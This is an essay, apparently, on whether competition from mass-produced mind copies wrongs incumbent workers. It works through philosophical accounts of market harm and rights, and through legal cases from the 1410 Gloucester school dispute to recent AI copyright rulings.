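They may have a way out, though. Alice is threatening Bob, so his payment is hardly a voluntary trade, and Endörfer accepts that the harm principle covers coercion and fraud in markets. Endörfer also notes that the river would end up equally clean if the court gave the right to the villagers, because the company would have to stop without being paid. Both outcomes are efficient, so a state could protect the villagers or Bob free of charge without reducing efficiency, whereas a tax on pears would reduce it.

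Still, efficiency cannot explain why Bob should keep his $51, since the outcome is efficient whether he pays or not. The explanation must be that he has a right to his legs, and anyone who wants to treat Ann differently has to show that she has no comparable right to her customers.

Suppose a firm in the lawyers' town plans to make 300 copies and keep whatever they earn above their running cost of 2 each. It expects a profit of 150. The incumbents would lose 250, so they could offer the firm 151 to make no copies, and both sides would gain. But the owners of the offices would then forgo the extra 500 that the copies would bring them, so they could outbid the incumbents. A bargain that included everyone would end the pollution in Endörfer's example, but in the town the copying would go ahead. It would still go ahead if the incumbents had a legal veto over it, but the others would have to pay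 them at least 250 first.

If lawyers had no insurance against competition from copies, the market outcome would usually be inefficient already, so a copier could not claim that every restriction upsets an efficient outcome.

### Property, consent and the welfare state

Endörfer considers three other defences of the exemption. The first appeals to property. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a lacemaker whose cupboard full of lace loses much of its value when someone else invents a machine that makes lace cheaply. Thomson thought the inventor had clearly infringed none of the lacemaker's rights, since he hadn't touched her lace. On this defence, CheapPears differs from Alice because it owns the pears it sells, while she does not own Bob's legs.

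Endörfer answers that this defence works only if the property rights are themselves just, which depends partly on what happens to other people when owners exercise them. He quotes Daniel Hausman, who pointed out in *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (1992) that price changes can starve people, or force them to leave their homes, families and countries to avoid starving. Hausman doubted that actions with such effects could "raise no questions of justice". When a critic asked for an argument that mass starvation is a question of justice, Hausman replied in a footnote that he doubted any premises for such an argument would be more secure than the claim itself.

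Starvation is a strong objection to property rules that allow it, but a weaker one to competition, because a guaranteed minimum income could prevent starvation without stopping anyone from selling pears. In the lawyers' town, a small part of the owners' gain would pay for that income.

A reviewer of Endörfer's paper also objected that if two people want to marry the same person, the one who is turned down may suffer badly, but nobody thinks the state should interfere. Endörfer replies that forcing someone to marry would severely limit their autonomy, and that it is unclear whether limits on what a company may sell would do anything similar. This reply may support limits on firms that make copies to hire out, but it gives less support to limits on a mind that wants to copy itself for its own reasons.

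The second defence is that people who enter a market consent to the risk of losing. Friedrich Hayek held that anyone who has agreed to play the game and profited from it must accept the results. Hausman and others have replied that most people cannot reasonably stay out of the market. A defender could answer that Ann at least chose to sell apples instead of lemons. But switching to lemons would burden her, just as moving away from the river would burden the villagers, and nobody thinks the villagers consent to the pollution by staying.

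Endörfer then tries a more generous test, which is whether a rational person would agree to take part because she could expect to gain. A rich person might agree, since her savings would protect her if she lost, but someone who could starve might not unless the state first redistributed some wealth. Similarly, the two people in the coin-toss example would accept copying only if the winner had promised to pay the loser something.

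The third defence is that a welfare state already compensates people such as Ann for market harms. Endörfer objects that ordinary taxpayers would then pay for a harm that CheapPears and its customers caused. If Alice broke Bob's legs, the state would not just pay his medical bills and leave her alone. Endörfer therefore wants the people who cause market harms to pay more than other taxpayers, though not necessarily the whole cost, and suggests progressive taxes or quotas.

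Alice deserves punishment because she has wronged Bob, so the comparison with her holds only if CheapPears has done something similar, which is the point in dispute. Someone can think that the office owners should pay most of the compensation because they gained most from the copies, without thinking that they deserve a penalty.

### When a loss counts as a harm

In *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, Kogelmann and Carroll (2024) find Endörfer's replies to these defences convincing. They agree that if losses like Ann's are harms, nothing exempts them from the harm principle. But they deny that a severe loss of welfare is enough to make something a harm.

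Kogelmann and Carroll offer a counterexample in which Taylor Swift is exhausted and wants to retire from music, which would devastate her fans. If every severe loss of welfare is a harm, the state has a reason to force her to keep performing. Endörfer could say that other reasons would outweigh this one, but Kogelmann and Carroll think forced labour should not even be up for discussion. They also doubt that the other reasons would always outweigh it, since someone who simply added up welfare might decide that the happiness of hundreds of millions of fans matters more than one singer's misery.

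Endörfer might reply that Swift only stops providing a benefit, and that this is different from causing harm. But Ann's customers also only stop providing a benefit when they take their business elsewhere, so by this reasoning they don't cause harm either. It is less clear that the reasoning applies to CheapPears, because Ann would still have a living if the company had stayed away. Someone who copies minds is in much the same position as the company.

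Kogelmann and Carroll prefer either of two narrower accounts of harm. On Feinberg's account, a loss is a harm only if it comes from a violation of the victim's rights. They find no right of Ann's that CheapPears violates. They think the most plausible candidate is a right to employment, but it would at most entitle her to work she finds reasonably satisfying, which they believe she could find in a normal labour market. If she could not, the state, not CheapPears, would have failed her, because the state would owe her the job.

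The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the other account, on which harming people means reducing their prospects. He holds that a person needs an adequate range of options, some with lasting consequences and some without. The options must allow people to develop their abilities and must differ in more than detail, so a choice among hundreds of identical houses would not be enough. Kogelmann and Carroll think Ann would usually still have an adequate range. She could use her knowledge of fruit at CheapPears, take a marketing job at a large firm, or go back to school to study medicine or data analytics.

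### When copies can do every other job

Each of those alternatives looks worse if copies can do any job. CheapPears could hire copies of an excellent fruit buyer, and the large firm could hire copies of its best marketer. By the time Ann qualified as a doctor, there might be thousands of copies of a better doctor. She could probably still find work, because employers will usually hire a human at a low enough wage, and some patients may insist on a human doctor. But a job that pays 2.50 is not a decent alternative if she needs 3 to live on.

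Kogelmann and Carroll rely on normal labour market conditions for both accounts of harm, and they explicitly exclude recessions and depressions. An economy in which copies compete for every job would resemble a depression for people who live by their wages, even if total output were rising, but not necessarily for people with property. A lawyer who owned a large share of the offices could lose her job and still have many good options, so on Raz's account the same copies might harm her colleague but not her.

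Kogelmann and Carroll discuss what happens if Ann's only remaining option is to pick up rubbish by the roadside. They admit that she has then suffered a harm on Raz's account, but they are not convinced that CheapPears inflicted it. Raz thinks people can cause harm by failing to act, and that governments must provide adequate options, so the government may be the one that harmed her. Employers who do not offer her a good job and shoppers who do not buy her apples could be responsible too, and Kogelmann and Carroll call her lack of options "overdetermined".

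An outcome is usually called overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Ann's case is different because she would have kept her stand if CheapPears had not come. Other people could have rescued her, but that does not show that the company played no part in reducing her prospects. If somebody pushes a child into a lake and the lifeguard does nothing, both contribute to the drowning.

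Even if the state alone is to blame, it can stop harming displaced workers only by giving them decent options. To do that, it would have to limit the number of copies or pay for the options, most likely by taxing people who had gained from copying. Kogelmann and Carroll's argument therefore doesn't rule out coercing copiers when decent jobs run out. If it succeeds, it shows only that copiers need not pay more than others who gained as much, a claim Endörfer denies.

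### Moral reasons that fall short of rights

Wilkinson (2022), in *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, asks what individuals should do when their choices change prices. A person may have a moral reason not to hurt others even if those people have no right to complain and no law should forbid the act. Wilkinson uses "market harm" more broadly than Endörfer, to mean any harm that someone causes by changing the prices or goods available to others.

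Wilkinson agrees that many market harms are innocent. Thomson's lace is one example, and another comes from Ronald Dworkin, who compared ordinary life to a race in which each swimmer keeps to a separate lane. Wilkinson finds three features in these cases:

- The stakes are low.
- The person who causes the loss gains about as much as the victim loses.
- The victim is freely trying to do the same thing to that person.

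Other market harms have none of these features. In Bengal in 1943, hoarders, speculators and panicked buyers drove the price of rice beyond what the poorest people could pay. About three million people died in the famine, although Bengal had just produced its largest rice crop to date. Wilkinson thinks this case also refutes the idea that people only have to follow the rules of a free market to do all they should.

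The stakes are clearly not low for a lawyer without savings who loses her practice to copies. Whether the maker of a new copy gains as much as others lose depends on how many copies already exist. In the lawyers' town, the first copy earns almost 5 and costs 2 to run, so its maker gains about 3, while the 100 incumbents lose about 2.50 between them. If a different person makes each copy, the gain and the loss are both roughly 2 at about the 56th copy. The 300th copy brings its maker 0.50 and costs the other 399 workers 1.25. The owners receive what the workers lose, but if they are much richer, the money probably matters less to them.

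The third feature is present when the other lawyers are also uploads who would gladly multiply, but not when they are humans who cannot copy themselves. Human lawyers may want the copies' clients, but they cannot harm the copies on the same scale. Wilkinson makes a similar point about poor consumers, who could not harm rich consumers nearly as much as rich consumers harm them.

### Ten dollars of wheat instead of quinoa

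Wilkinson also estimates how much money an ordinary purchase moves between other people. When someone buys more of a good, its price rises slightly, so all its other buyers pay more and its producers earn more. The amount transferred is approximately

A ≈ S / (s + d).

Here S is the amount spent. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which buyers cut back. For quinoa, Wilkinson uses 0.43 and 0.29, so spending $10 moves about $13.90 from consumers, who are mostly rich, to producers, who are mostly poor. For wheat, estimates of the elasticities vary widely, so spending $10 moves between $4.92 and $66.67 from poorer consumers to richer producers. Someone who spends $10 on wheat instead of quinoa causes the second transfer and prevents the first, which by Wilkinson's calculation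 leaves the poor roughly $19 to $81 worse off relative to the rich.

These figures are rough. Wilkinson judges wealth by nationality, which puts India among the rich producers of wheat and Italy among its poor consumers. He treats $13.90 as a minimum for quinoa, but a footnote says that global demand probably responds more to price than the Peruvian estimate he uses, which would make $13.90 a maximum. The calculation also concerns wholesale prices, and with bananas only about 12% of what a shopper pays goes to the growers and their workers.

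The general point does not depend on the exact figures. In Wilkinson's view, a shopper who likes wheat and quinoa equally, and would pay the same for either, has a decisive moral reason to choose quinoa. If the shopper strongly prefers wheat, whether they should still choose quinoa depends on how much people may favour their own interests.

The formula also works for an additional seller. Suppose the lawyers in the town work the same hours at any wage, so s is 0. Employers hire about 2% more lawyers when the wage falls by 1%, so d is 2. For each new copy, the other lawyers therefore lose an amount equal to half of the copy's earnings, and the owners gain that amount, so the losses are the same as before.

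Wilkinson's argument also helps answer the worry that a single copy does too little damage to matter. Prices often stay the same after one purchase and then jump once sales pass some threshold. If a threshold comes every 1,000 apples, and a shopper doesn't know how close the next one is, one more apple has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the whole jump. On average, the effect is as large as if the price had moved slightly with every apple. For someone very poor, losing a few cents can also mean missing a meal. A copier therefore could not assume that one more copy was harmless just because most copies make no visible difference to anyone.

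This moral reason applies mainly to the copier, who could simply have decided not to make the copy. Once a copy exists, it may have to work to pay for the computer it runs on, and Wilkinson allows that people may be excused from avoiding market harms when doing so would be a great burden.

Clients have limited influence on wages when they choose whom to hire. Wilkinson notes that buying a banana from a rich country still raises the price of bananas from Ecuador, because buyers treat them as substitutes. Likewise, if copies and humans are equally good lawyers, choosing a human over a copy gives that person a job but doesn't raise the going wage.

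### Whether such effects fade when the entrants are copies

Kogelmann and Carroll grant for the sake of argument that market harms give people moral reasons, but think these reasons rarely decide what anyone should do. When a price rises, new producers enter the market and bring it down. Quinoa, for example, rose from about $0.25 a pound in 2000 to around $4, then fell to about $0.60 by the end of 2014 as farmers elsewhere began to grow it. Kogelmann and Carroll compare a button that gives a poor Bolivian $100 next year with one that gives the same person $100 a year for fifty years. There is a reason to press either button, but the reason to press the first is much weaker.

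Wilkinson partly anticipated this. His estimates of s describe the long run, after farmers have had years to respond, so they already allow for some new production. The fall in the price of quinoa suggests they may not allow for enough. Neither Endörfer nor Wilkinson seems to have published a reply to Kogelmann and Carroll.

In the quinoa example, new suppliers undo a rise in price. When the new suppliers are copies, their arrival lowers the wage, which could recover only if some lawyers left or demand grew. If all 100 humans gave up law and left the work to the 300 copies, the wage would rise from 2.50 to about 2.89, which is still less than a human needs. Since that wage would be well above a copy's running cost of 2, copiers would have a reason to replace the humans who had left.

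Higher demand would not help for long either. Suppose copiers have already filled the town with 625 lawyers and the wage has fallen to 2. If clients then became willing to pay twice as much for every contract, the wage would jump to 4, but copiers would make more copies until there were 2,500 lawyers and the wage was back at 2. In Wilkinson's formula, s is now so large that additional spending transfers almost nothing. So Kogelmann and Carroll are right that a benefit to producers can disappear as suppliers enter, but the harm to incumbent lawyers would remain.

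They also argue that high prices encourage people to look for substitutes. In sixteenth-century England, a shortage made wood expensive, which led to better ways of using coal. They imagine a well-meaning person who buys extra timber to help poor timber producers, and so hastens the switch to coal that ruins them. Clients who paid human lawyers more out of sympathy could make the same mistake, because higher fees would make it more profitable to copy a lawyer. The timber producers in the story did not get their customers back once people had switched to coal, so the example does not suggest that market harms are temporary.

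## Whether the loser has a right against the copier

The dispute over Endörfer's apple seller, Ann, kept returning to whether she has a right to her customers, as Bob has a right to his legs. People use "right" to mean several different things, which the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. A claim is a right against someone who owes the holder a matching duty. If a lawyer writes a contract for a client who agreed to pay $500 for it, the lawyer has a claim to the money and the client has a duty to pay. A liberty is only the absence of a duty. When two people run for the last seat on a bus, both are at liberty to take it. Neither has a duty to leave it for the other, so the one who ends up standing never had a claim to it.

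If one person is at liberty to compete with another, the other has no claim to be spared the competition. Suppose a lawyer has a claim that a firm not make 300 copies of a mind. The firm then has a duty to her not to make them. If she has no such claim, the firm is at liberty to make them as far as she is concerned, though it may owe that duty to somebody else. A firm that stole a mind and copied it would wrong the person it stole from, even if the other lawyers in town had no complaint.

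Liberties usually come with some claims that protect them. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, quotes Richard Posner's example of someone who opens a petrol station opposite another one and draws away its customers. Drawing away customers is very different from destroying the rival's pumps. The lawyer's right to practise similarly includes a liberty to look for clients and a claim that nobody lock her out of her office or threaten her visitors. It doesn't give her a claim that clients will come. Copies, as persons, have the same liberty and protection.

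### Lace in a cupboard and swimmers in lanes

Thomson's lacemaker lost nothing she had a claim to when a machine made her cupboardful of lace much less valuable. Owning the lace gives her a claim that nobody steal or burn it, but not a claim that anyone pay a particular price for it.

In the passage that Wilkinson quotes, Thomson treats the verdict as obvious and does not explain it further. Ronald Dworkin offered an explanation in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he distinguished "bare competition harm" from deliberate harm. He compared competitors to swimmers in separate lanes, each of whom may concentrate on their own race even though someone else must lose. He also gave the example of a small grocer who suffers because a supermarket chain chooses the same town. Dworkin contrasted such losses with cases in which others take over a decision that belongs to the victim, such as what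 happens to her body. Cornell describes this as crossing into another person's lane.

On this account, a firm that copied the lawyer's mind without her permission would wrong her, because it would have decided for her how to use her mind. It would not wrong her by copying a willing colleague instead, however many clients she lost.

Dworkin's reason was that people are responsible for making something of their own lives, and nobody could do so if they had to avoid every choice that left a rival worse off. He applied this even to a case of life and death, in which two hikers bitten by a snake race for the only dose of antidote. Dworkin thought the hiker who reached it first was allowed to drink it and let the other die, though the slower one was not allowed to kill to get it.

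Clayton and Stemplowska (2014), in *Dignified Morality*, change the hikers' story. Suppose one hiker, Ailsa, has a gene that lets her survive snake bites after a week of agony, while the other, Ben, will die without the antidote. They find it plausible that Ailsa isn't permitted to take it, even if she gets there first. They also report that many people would object if she won only because her rich parents had bought her better running shoes. Real swimming races have rules against drugs and helpful equipment that isn't available to everyone. Clayton and Stemplowska conclude that competition harm is sometimes permissible, depending on what each side stands to lose and how the winner got the advantage.

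Dworkin had a stricter rule for accidents, which makes people liable for damage they could have prevented at a smaller loss to themselves than the damage was likely to cause others. Clayton and Stemplowska see no obvious reason why a similar rule should not apply to competition. In the lawyers' town, the maker of the first copy would owe nothing, because the maker gains more than the other lawyers lose, but by the 300th copy the maker gains less than the other lawyers lose and would be liable. But comparing only these two sides would repeat Pigou's mistake by ignoring what the office owners gain. Clayton and Stemplowska allow for such benefits, accepting, for example, that an employer may hire a privileged but skilled candidate if the benefits to others outweigh the loss to those passed over.

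### The rights that Ann might claim

Kogelmann and Carroll ask which of Ann's rights CheapPears could have violated when it put her out of business. The simplest would be a right not to face competition. They reject it because moral rights have to be universal, so if Ann has this right, everyone does. CheapPears would then have the same right against Ann, and she would violate it by selling apples.

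Ann might answer that CheapPears is a company, and that only people have such rights. But this answer would not work against another person who opened a fruit stall. Nor could a lawyer give it about copies, if copies are persons.

Ann could instead argue that she has the right because she was there first. Everyone would then have a right that nobody enter a market they already serve, and Ann would not have violated CheapPears's right, because CheapPears came later. But most people join a trade after somebody else. Every human lawyer in town except the first would have violated the rights of those already there. The last of the 100, for example, lowered the wage from about 5.03 to 5 when she arrived, so she would have violated the rights of the other 99.

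A right against all competition does not strictly contradict itself, since everyone could respect it by never selling anything that somebody else sells. But Ann wanted the right to keep her stall, and she would probably have to close the stall to respect the same right in others.

Kogelmann and Carroll also reject a right to run a successful business. To guarantee it, the state would have to make people shop where they don't want to, or subsidise every business that loses money. They note that even philosophers who believe in a right to run a business mean only a right to try. In Hohfeld's terms, the right to try is a liberty with some protection around it, and Ann still has it after CheapPears arrives.

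A right to employment is more plausible, but as Kogelmann and Carroll argue, it would be a claim against the state rather than CheapPears. They mention the economist Pavlina Tcherneva, who wants governments to provide work through public projects. The right could not guarantee everyone their favourite job, because too many people would become rock stars or athletes and too few would grow food.

### A narrower right against mass-produced copies

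The lawyer could claim only that nobody may mass-produce copies of a mind and put them to work in her trade. Everyone could have this right without violating it, so the objection to a right against all competition doesn't apply. A human lawyer wouldn't violate it by practising law, and neither would a copy, because the right forbids making copies in bulk, not being one. The copies would have the right too, and it could be valuable to them, since the next batch would lower their wages as well.

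But this test can only show that a supposed right is absurd, not that anyone has it, because it is easy to invent rights that pass. For example, Thomson's lacemaker could claim a right not to compete with machine-made lace. That right passes because every lacemaker could have it and respect it by working by hand, yet Thomson's verdict that the inventor violated no right still seems correct.

Limiting the right to mass-produced copies is also a problem, because wages can fall just as far when every lawyer makes only a few copies. To protect wages, the right would have to limit the total number of copies in the trade. A copier could then violate it without knowing, because whether one more copy was too many would depend on how many copies everyone else had made.

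Joseph Raz held that people have a right when an interest of theirs is important enough to place others under a duty. A lawyer's interest in making a living is certainly important. But in the town, the office owners could bring every incumbent up to a living wage with a tenth of what they gain from the copies, and the copies could keep working. Her interest therefore supports a claim to an income more directly than a claim that nobody make copies.

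A better argument starts from Dworkin's defence of competition. He permitted competition because people could not lead their lives without it, but a ban on mass copying would leave everyone who already exists, human or copy, free to apply for any job and open any business. Clayton and Stemplowska point out that the person who gets the job or the house on the hill could lead their own life without it. A firm that wants 300 copied lawyers to hire out has an even weaker case. Clayton and Stemplowska make an exception for love, because nobody else could allocate a person's affections without taking over that person's decision. A mind that wanted a copy of itself for personal reasons might ask for a similar exception.

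This removes one reason to think that a firm must be free to copy on a large scale. It doesn't yet show that the firm owes it to the lawyer to refrain. A limit on copying might exist for the sake of the public or the copies themselves, and the firm would then owe its duty to them rather than to the lawyer.

Cornell proposes tests for whether a supposed right explains why someone was wronged. The right should belong to the victim in particular, and ideally it should describe what she has lost. It should also do more than label certain acts as wrongs. A homeowner's right to her house, for instance, lets her invite people in as well as keep them out. Hohfeld called this kind of ability a power.

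If the lawyer had a claim against copying, she could presumably waive it, perhaps for money. Suppose again that a firm would earn 150 from making 300 copies, the office owners would gain 500, and each of the 100 incumbents would lose 2.50. If 99 of them accepted 2.50 for their permission, the last could demand up to 402.50, the rest of the gains, and her refusal would stop the copying altogether. This veto would give her far more control over other people than she needs to protect her income. A rule that let the firm go ahead if it covered her loss would also protect her income.

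In Cornell's own view, a competitor can be wronged without having had any right of this kind. If a business gets ahead by deceiving customers or mistreating its workers, an honest rival has a personal grievance, even though the rules it broke exist to protect other people. A human lawyer might therefore have a complaint against a firm that broke a public limit on copying or undercut her by abusing its copies, but she would have no such complaint against a firm that followed the rules.

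### Who would owe the duty?

A copy that is already running cannot owe the lawyer a duty to stay out of work. It has to pay for the computer it runs on, and it is as free to earn the money as she is. If the original planned the copying to take over the market, the copy will remember making the plan. It might then share responsibility and owe part of any compensation, but it would still be free to work.

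The clients don't owe her their business either. If they had a duty to keep hiring her, she would in effect have a right to a successful business, which Kogelmann and Carroll reject. The office owners are also free to hire copies, although they may have to share what they gain.

The copier is in a different position, because deciding not to make a copy does not stop an existing person from earning a living. Unlike a rejected job applicant, a copy that was never made cannot resent the decision. A duty not to copy would therefore have to apply before the copying. Afterwards, the copier could owe the incumbents compensation, but could not undo the decision by shutting down the copy, who would by then be a person.

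If the lawyer had copied herself too, her complaint would be weaker. If all 100 lawyers in a town made three copies each, each lawyer would have treated the others exactly as they treated her.

The state is easier to hold responsible than hundreds of separate copiers, each of whom caused a small part of the fall in wages. It decides whether copying is legal, and it can tax the people who gain. But any claim the lawyer has as a citizen would also belong to copies who are citizens. A state that guaranteed everyone a job would have to find one for each new copy, so it would probably need to control copying to keep its promise. The lawyer could then object if the state allowed unlimited copying and left her without work.

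### The comparison with immigration

Workers who face competition from immigrants make a similar complaint. Huemer (2010), in *Is There a Right to Immigrate?*, imagines competing for a job against one other candidate, Bob, who will accept less pay. In the example, Huemer physically stops Bob from getting to his interview, and later explains that he would otherwise have lost the job or had to accept a lower salary. Nobody would think this a good excuse. Huemer concludes that an interest in facing less competition does not cancel or outweigh another person's right to be free from seriously harmful coercion.

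Huemer applies the same reasoning to governments, which he agrees have special duties to their citizens. A father may feed his daughter before he feeds a stranger, but he may not stop a starving man from reaching the market so that his daughter can buy cheaper bread. He also denies that a state's duties to its poorest citizens outweigh the migrant's right.

An existing copy is in Bob's position. If the human lawyers cut off its connection to keep it away from a client, they would be doing to it what Huemer does to Bob. So would a government that refused to let a copy from abroad work in the town, at least if the copy badly needed the income.

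A ban on making a new copy would coerce the copier, since the copy doesn't exist yet. Huemer's argument depends on how badly coercion hurts its victim. In the town example, the firm would lose a profit of 150, which is hardly comparable to starvation. His argument is therefore a much stronger defense of existing copies than of the freedom to make more.

The best reply to Huemer, for immigrants as well as copies, is that the number of newcomers matters. He is discussing modest losses. He cites an estimate that immigration in the 1980s may have reduced wages by 1–2% in the most affected American industries, and by 5% for high school dropouts. He also stipulates that Bob needs the job at least as much as his rival, and he accepts that coercion may be justified if it prevents something much worse. The political philosopher Brian Barry predicted that if the United States opened its borders, at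 least a billion people would move there, and its public services and standard of living would collapse. Huemer responds in part that this estimate is far too high. It would be hard to say with confidence that a similar estimate for copies was too high, and in the lawyers' town wages fall by half.

This reply may justify a limit on arrivals, but it doesn't show that Bob wrongs his rival by going to the interview. Each of a billion immigrants could be at liberty to look for work even if a government had good reason to limit their number. Huemer also argues that a government may not use more harmful coercion than it needs. If it worries about the cost of public services, it could charge immigrants higher taxes instead of excluding them. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to protect lawyers' incomes should tax the gains from copying before it stops any existing copy from working.

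### Market share, wages and livelihood

The lawyer's weakest claim is to her market share. As Cornell points out, nobody owns their customers, suppliers or share of a market. A client who has signed a contract owes her what it promises, but is free to leave when it ends. A claim to keep a tenth of the market would be a claim that a tenth of the clients must keep choosing her.

She has a stronger claim to wages, but only to wages somebody has agreed to pay her. The going rate depends on what many other people offer and accept, and no single employer owes her a duty to keep it at 5. The law could give her a claim to a minimum wage, but that would not guarantee her a job. If the town set the minimum at 3 after the copies arrived, employers would hire only about 278 of the 400 lawyers. If they chose at random, about 30 of the 100 humans would have no work.

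She might instead claim a share of what the office owners gain. Dworkin based people's property rights on the "settled political arrangement", but Clayton and Stemplowska object that the arrangement itself has to be fair. They imagine two groups of shipwreck survivors who reach an uninhabited island. The better swimmers get there first and take the best land, leaving the others a poorer but adequate part. Clayton and Stemplowska think the first group acts wrongly, because everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of the island's natural resources. If the owners of the town's offices got their land in a similar way, the lawyers may have a claim to part of the rent. They would have had that claim before anyone made a copy, though copying makes it more valuable. The copies could make the same claim.

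The case is strongest for the lawyer's livelihood, because she needs 3 to live on whatever the going rate is. Even if copiers filled the town with 625 lawyers and the wage fell to 2, it would cost only 100 to raise the 100 human lawyers' incomes back to 3. The office owners would then receive 1,250, up from 500 before the copies came. A state that can collect that money can meet her claim without limiting the number of copies.

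If the state will not help the lawyer and the copier knows it, the case of Ailsa and Ben gives her a direct argument against the copier. Ailsa may have to leave the antidote because Ben stands to lose so much more than she does. Similarly, a firm that expected to earn 150 from its 300 copies might have a duty not to make them without first ensuring that the incumbents could live. At a wage of 2.50, that would cost it 50, a third of its profit. But the lawyer would have the same argument against the inventor of a machine that left her equally poor. Her claim would depend on her need and the firm's ability to meet it at a modest cost, not on whether her competitors were copies.

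## How courts have treated losses from competition

Judges have heard complaints like the lawyer's for more than six hundred years. In 1410 two masters of the grammar school in Gloucester sued a teacher who had opened a rival school in the town, and lost. They had been charging 40 pence, or sometimes two shillings, per child each quarter, but could get only 12 pence after the rival school opened.

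William Hankford, one of the judges, said a person can suffer *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal injury. A miller who lost money because customers went to a neighbour's new mill could not sue, he said, but could if the neighbour stopped the water from reaching his mill. Viner's distinction between pecuniary and technological effects, drawn five centuries later, separates the two cases in the same way, since a miller without water cannot grind at any price. Judge Hill thought it charitable for another competent teacher to come, because it made life easier for the people of the town.

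The judges also had narrower reasons. The masters said they held their posts from a local prior, who had the right to appoint Gloucester's schoolmasters. Chief Justice Thirning replied that a royal court could not examine that right, because teaching children was a spiritual matter. The masters' lawyer then pointed out that a market owner could sue someone who set up another market nearby. Hankford answered that the market owner had a lasting property right, while the masters held their posts only for an uncertain time.

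Medieval English law protected people from competition only if they held a special right, such as a royal grant of a market. A legislature could give human lawyers a similar right today, but by Hankford's reasoning they would not have one merely because they were there before the copies.

### Guns, rebates and a banker's barbershop

The Latin phrase names a result but gives no test for which losses count as injuries. Later judges mostly decided whether a loss counted by asking what the rival had done and why.

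In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble kept a pond with decoy ducks, where he trapped wild ducks for sale. Hickeringill fired guns nearby to scare them off. The wild ducks did not yet belong to anyone, but a jury awarded Keeble £20. Chief Justice Holt upheld the award because Hickeringill had obstructed Keeble's trade instead of competing in it. Holt said Keeble would have had no case if Hickeringill had drawn the ducks to his own decoy pond next door, since he was as free to keep one as Keeble was. Holt applied the same reasoning to schools. A new school may attract an old school's pupils, but a man who waits by the road with guns and frightens the children away must pay for the loss.

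*Mogul Steamship v McGregor* (1892) tested how far competitors could go without using violence. A group of shipowners who carried tea from China wanted to keep the trade to themselves. They gave a 5% rebate to merchants who used only their ships, told their agents not to work for Mogul, and sent ships to underbid Mogul's wherever it looked for cargo. Freight rates fell so far that Mogul had to carry tea at a loss. It sued for conspiracy and lost in every court, up to and including the House of Lords.

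The shipowners meant to drive Mogul out, but they did it to protect and increase their own profits, and they used neither violence nor fraud. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen gave a practical reason for not extending liability further. If a trader could sue over unfairly low prices, judges and juries would have to decide what a fair price was, and he thought they had no standard for doing so.

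A lineage that ran its copies at a loss until the human lawyers gave up, and then raised its fees, would be acting much as the shipowners did. Under *Mogul*, the lawyers could not sue. But legislatures have since passed competition statutes that forbid some of these tactics, so the lineage might be breaking the law.

In *Tuttle v Buck* (1909), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a man can wrong a competitor by opening a business only to ruin him. Tuttle had been a village barber for ten years. He alleged that Buck, a rich banker, had opened a second barbershop and installed other barbers in it only to ruin him, not to make money. The court said that when a man opens a business at a loss purely to destroy someone else's, and means to close it once he has succeeded, calling this competition is "a perversion of terms". The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue and did not establish that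 Tuttle's allegations were true.

The Minnesota court decided *Tuttle v Buck* on the banker's purpose, which not every court would have done. In *Allen v Flood* (1898), the House of Lords held that a bad motive does not make an otherwise lawful act a legal wrong. Tuttle's loss of customers was also the same whatever Buck's motive. Even if the Minnesota court was right, its rule would apply to few copiers, since most would make copies for the money. It would cover someone who copied a lawyer 300 times to settle a grudge. Tuttle sued the banker rather than the barbers who worked in the shop, and a lawyer in his position would likewise sue the copier rather than the copies.

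### Selling a rival's news

*International News Service v Associated Press* (1918) made another form of competition a legal wrong. Both agencies sold news to papers across the United States. During the First World War, Britain and France stopped International News Service from using their cables. Its staff copied war news from Associated Press bulletin boards and early editions of eastern newspapers, and telegraphed it to their customers. Because of the time difference, western papers could sometimes print the news as early as the Associated Press's own members.

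The Supreme Court ruled for the Associated Press, even though facts cannot be copyrighted and anyone who bought a newspaper could repeat what it said. The majority treated fresh news as a kind of property between the two agencies, though not against the public. In its view, International News Service was trying "to reap where it has not sown" by taking news a competitor had spent money to gather and selling it while it was still valuable.

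Justice Holmes thought the only wrong was letting readers believe that International News Service had gathered the news itself, and he would have let it keep using the news if it gave credit. Justice Brandeis dissented in full. He argued that people often profit from knowledge that others paid to produce, and that the law usually allows it. If news agencies needed an exception, he thought Congress could investigate and set its limits better than judges could.

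In practice, courts have mostly sided with Brandeis. They call the wrong misappropriation and have kept it narrow. In *Cheney Brothers v Doris Silk* (1929), a federal appeals court refused to help a silk maker whose rival copied one of its successful patterns and sold it for less. In *NBA v Motorola* (1997), another federal appeals court refused to stop a pager service from sending out live basketball scores. The court accepted that a business might still sue a competitor for free-riding on its work to gather time-sensitive news, but Motorola's partner had paid its own reporters to collect the scores.

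A firm that copies a willing lawyer who paid for her own training resembles Motorola, because it takes clients from the other lawyers in town without using anything they produced. A firm that took those lawyers' newest research and had its copies sell it the same day would be closer to International News Service.

### Two judges on machine-made books

Copyright gives authors who sue AI companies a claim that the schoolmasters lacked. They can sue people who reproduce their books without permission, and developers reproduce books when they train a language model on them. The developers reply that this is fair use, a defence under which American courts consider four factors. The fourth is the effect of the use on the market for the original work or on its value.

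That effect is easy to see if the model repeats whole chapters. It is harder to judge when a model writes new books that copy nobody's sentences but compete for the same readers. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office argued that the fourth factor covers such losses too, and called the problem market dilution. If thousands of machine-written romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the system learned from. The Office acknowledged that courts had little experience with this idea. It also said that some uses may be fair and others may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) reports.

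The following month, two federal judges in the same California district disagreed about dilution. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the language model Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this distinction nuanced. Alsup compared the authors' worry about competing books to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from such competition.

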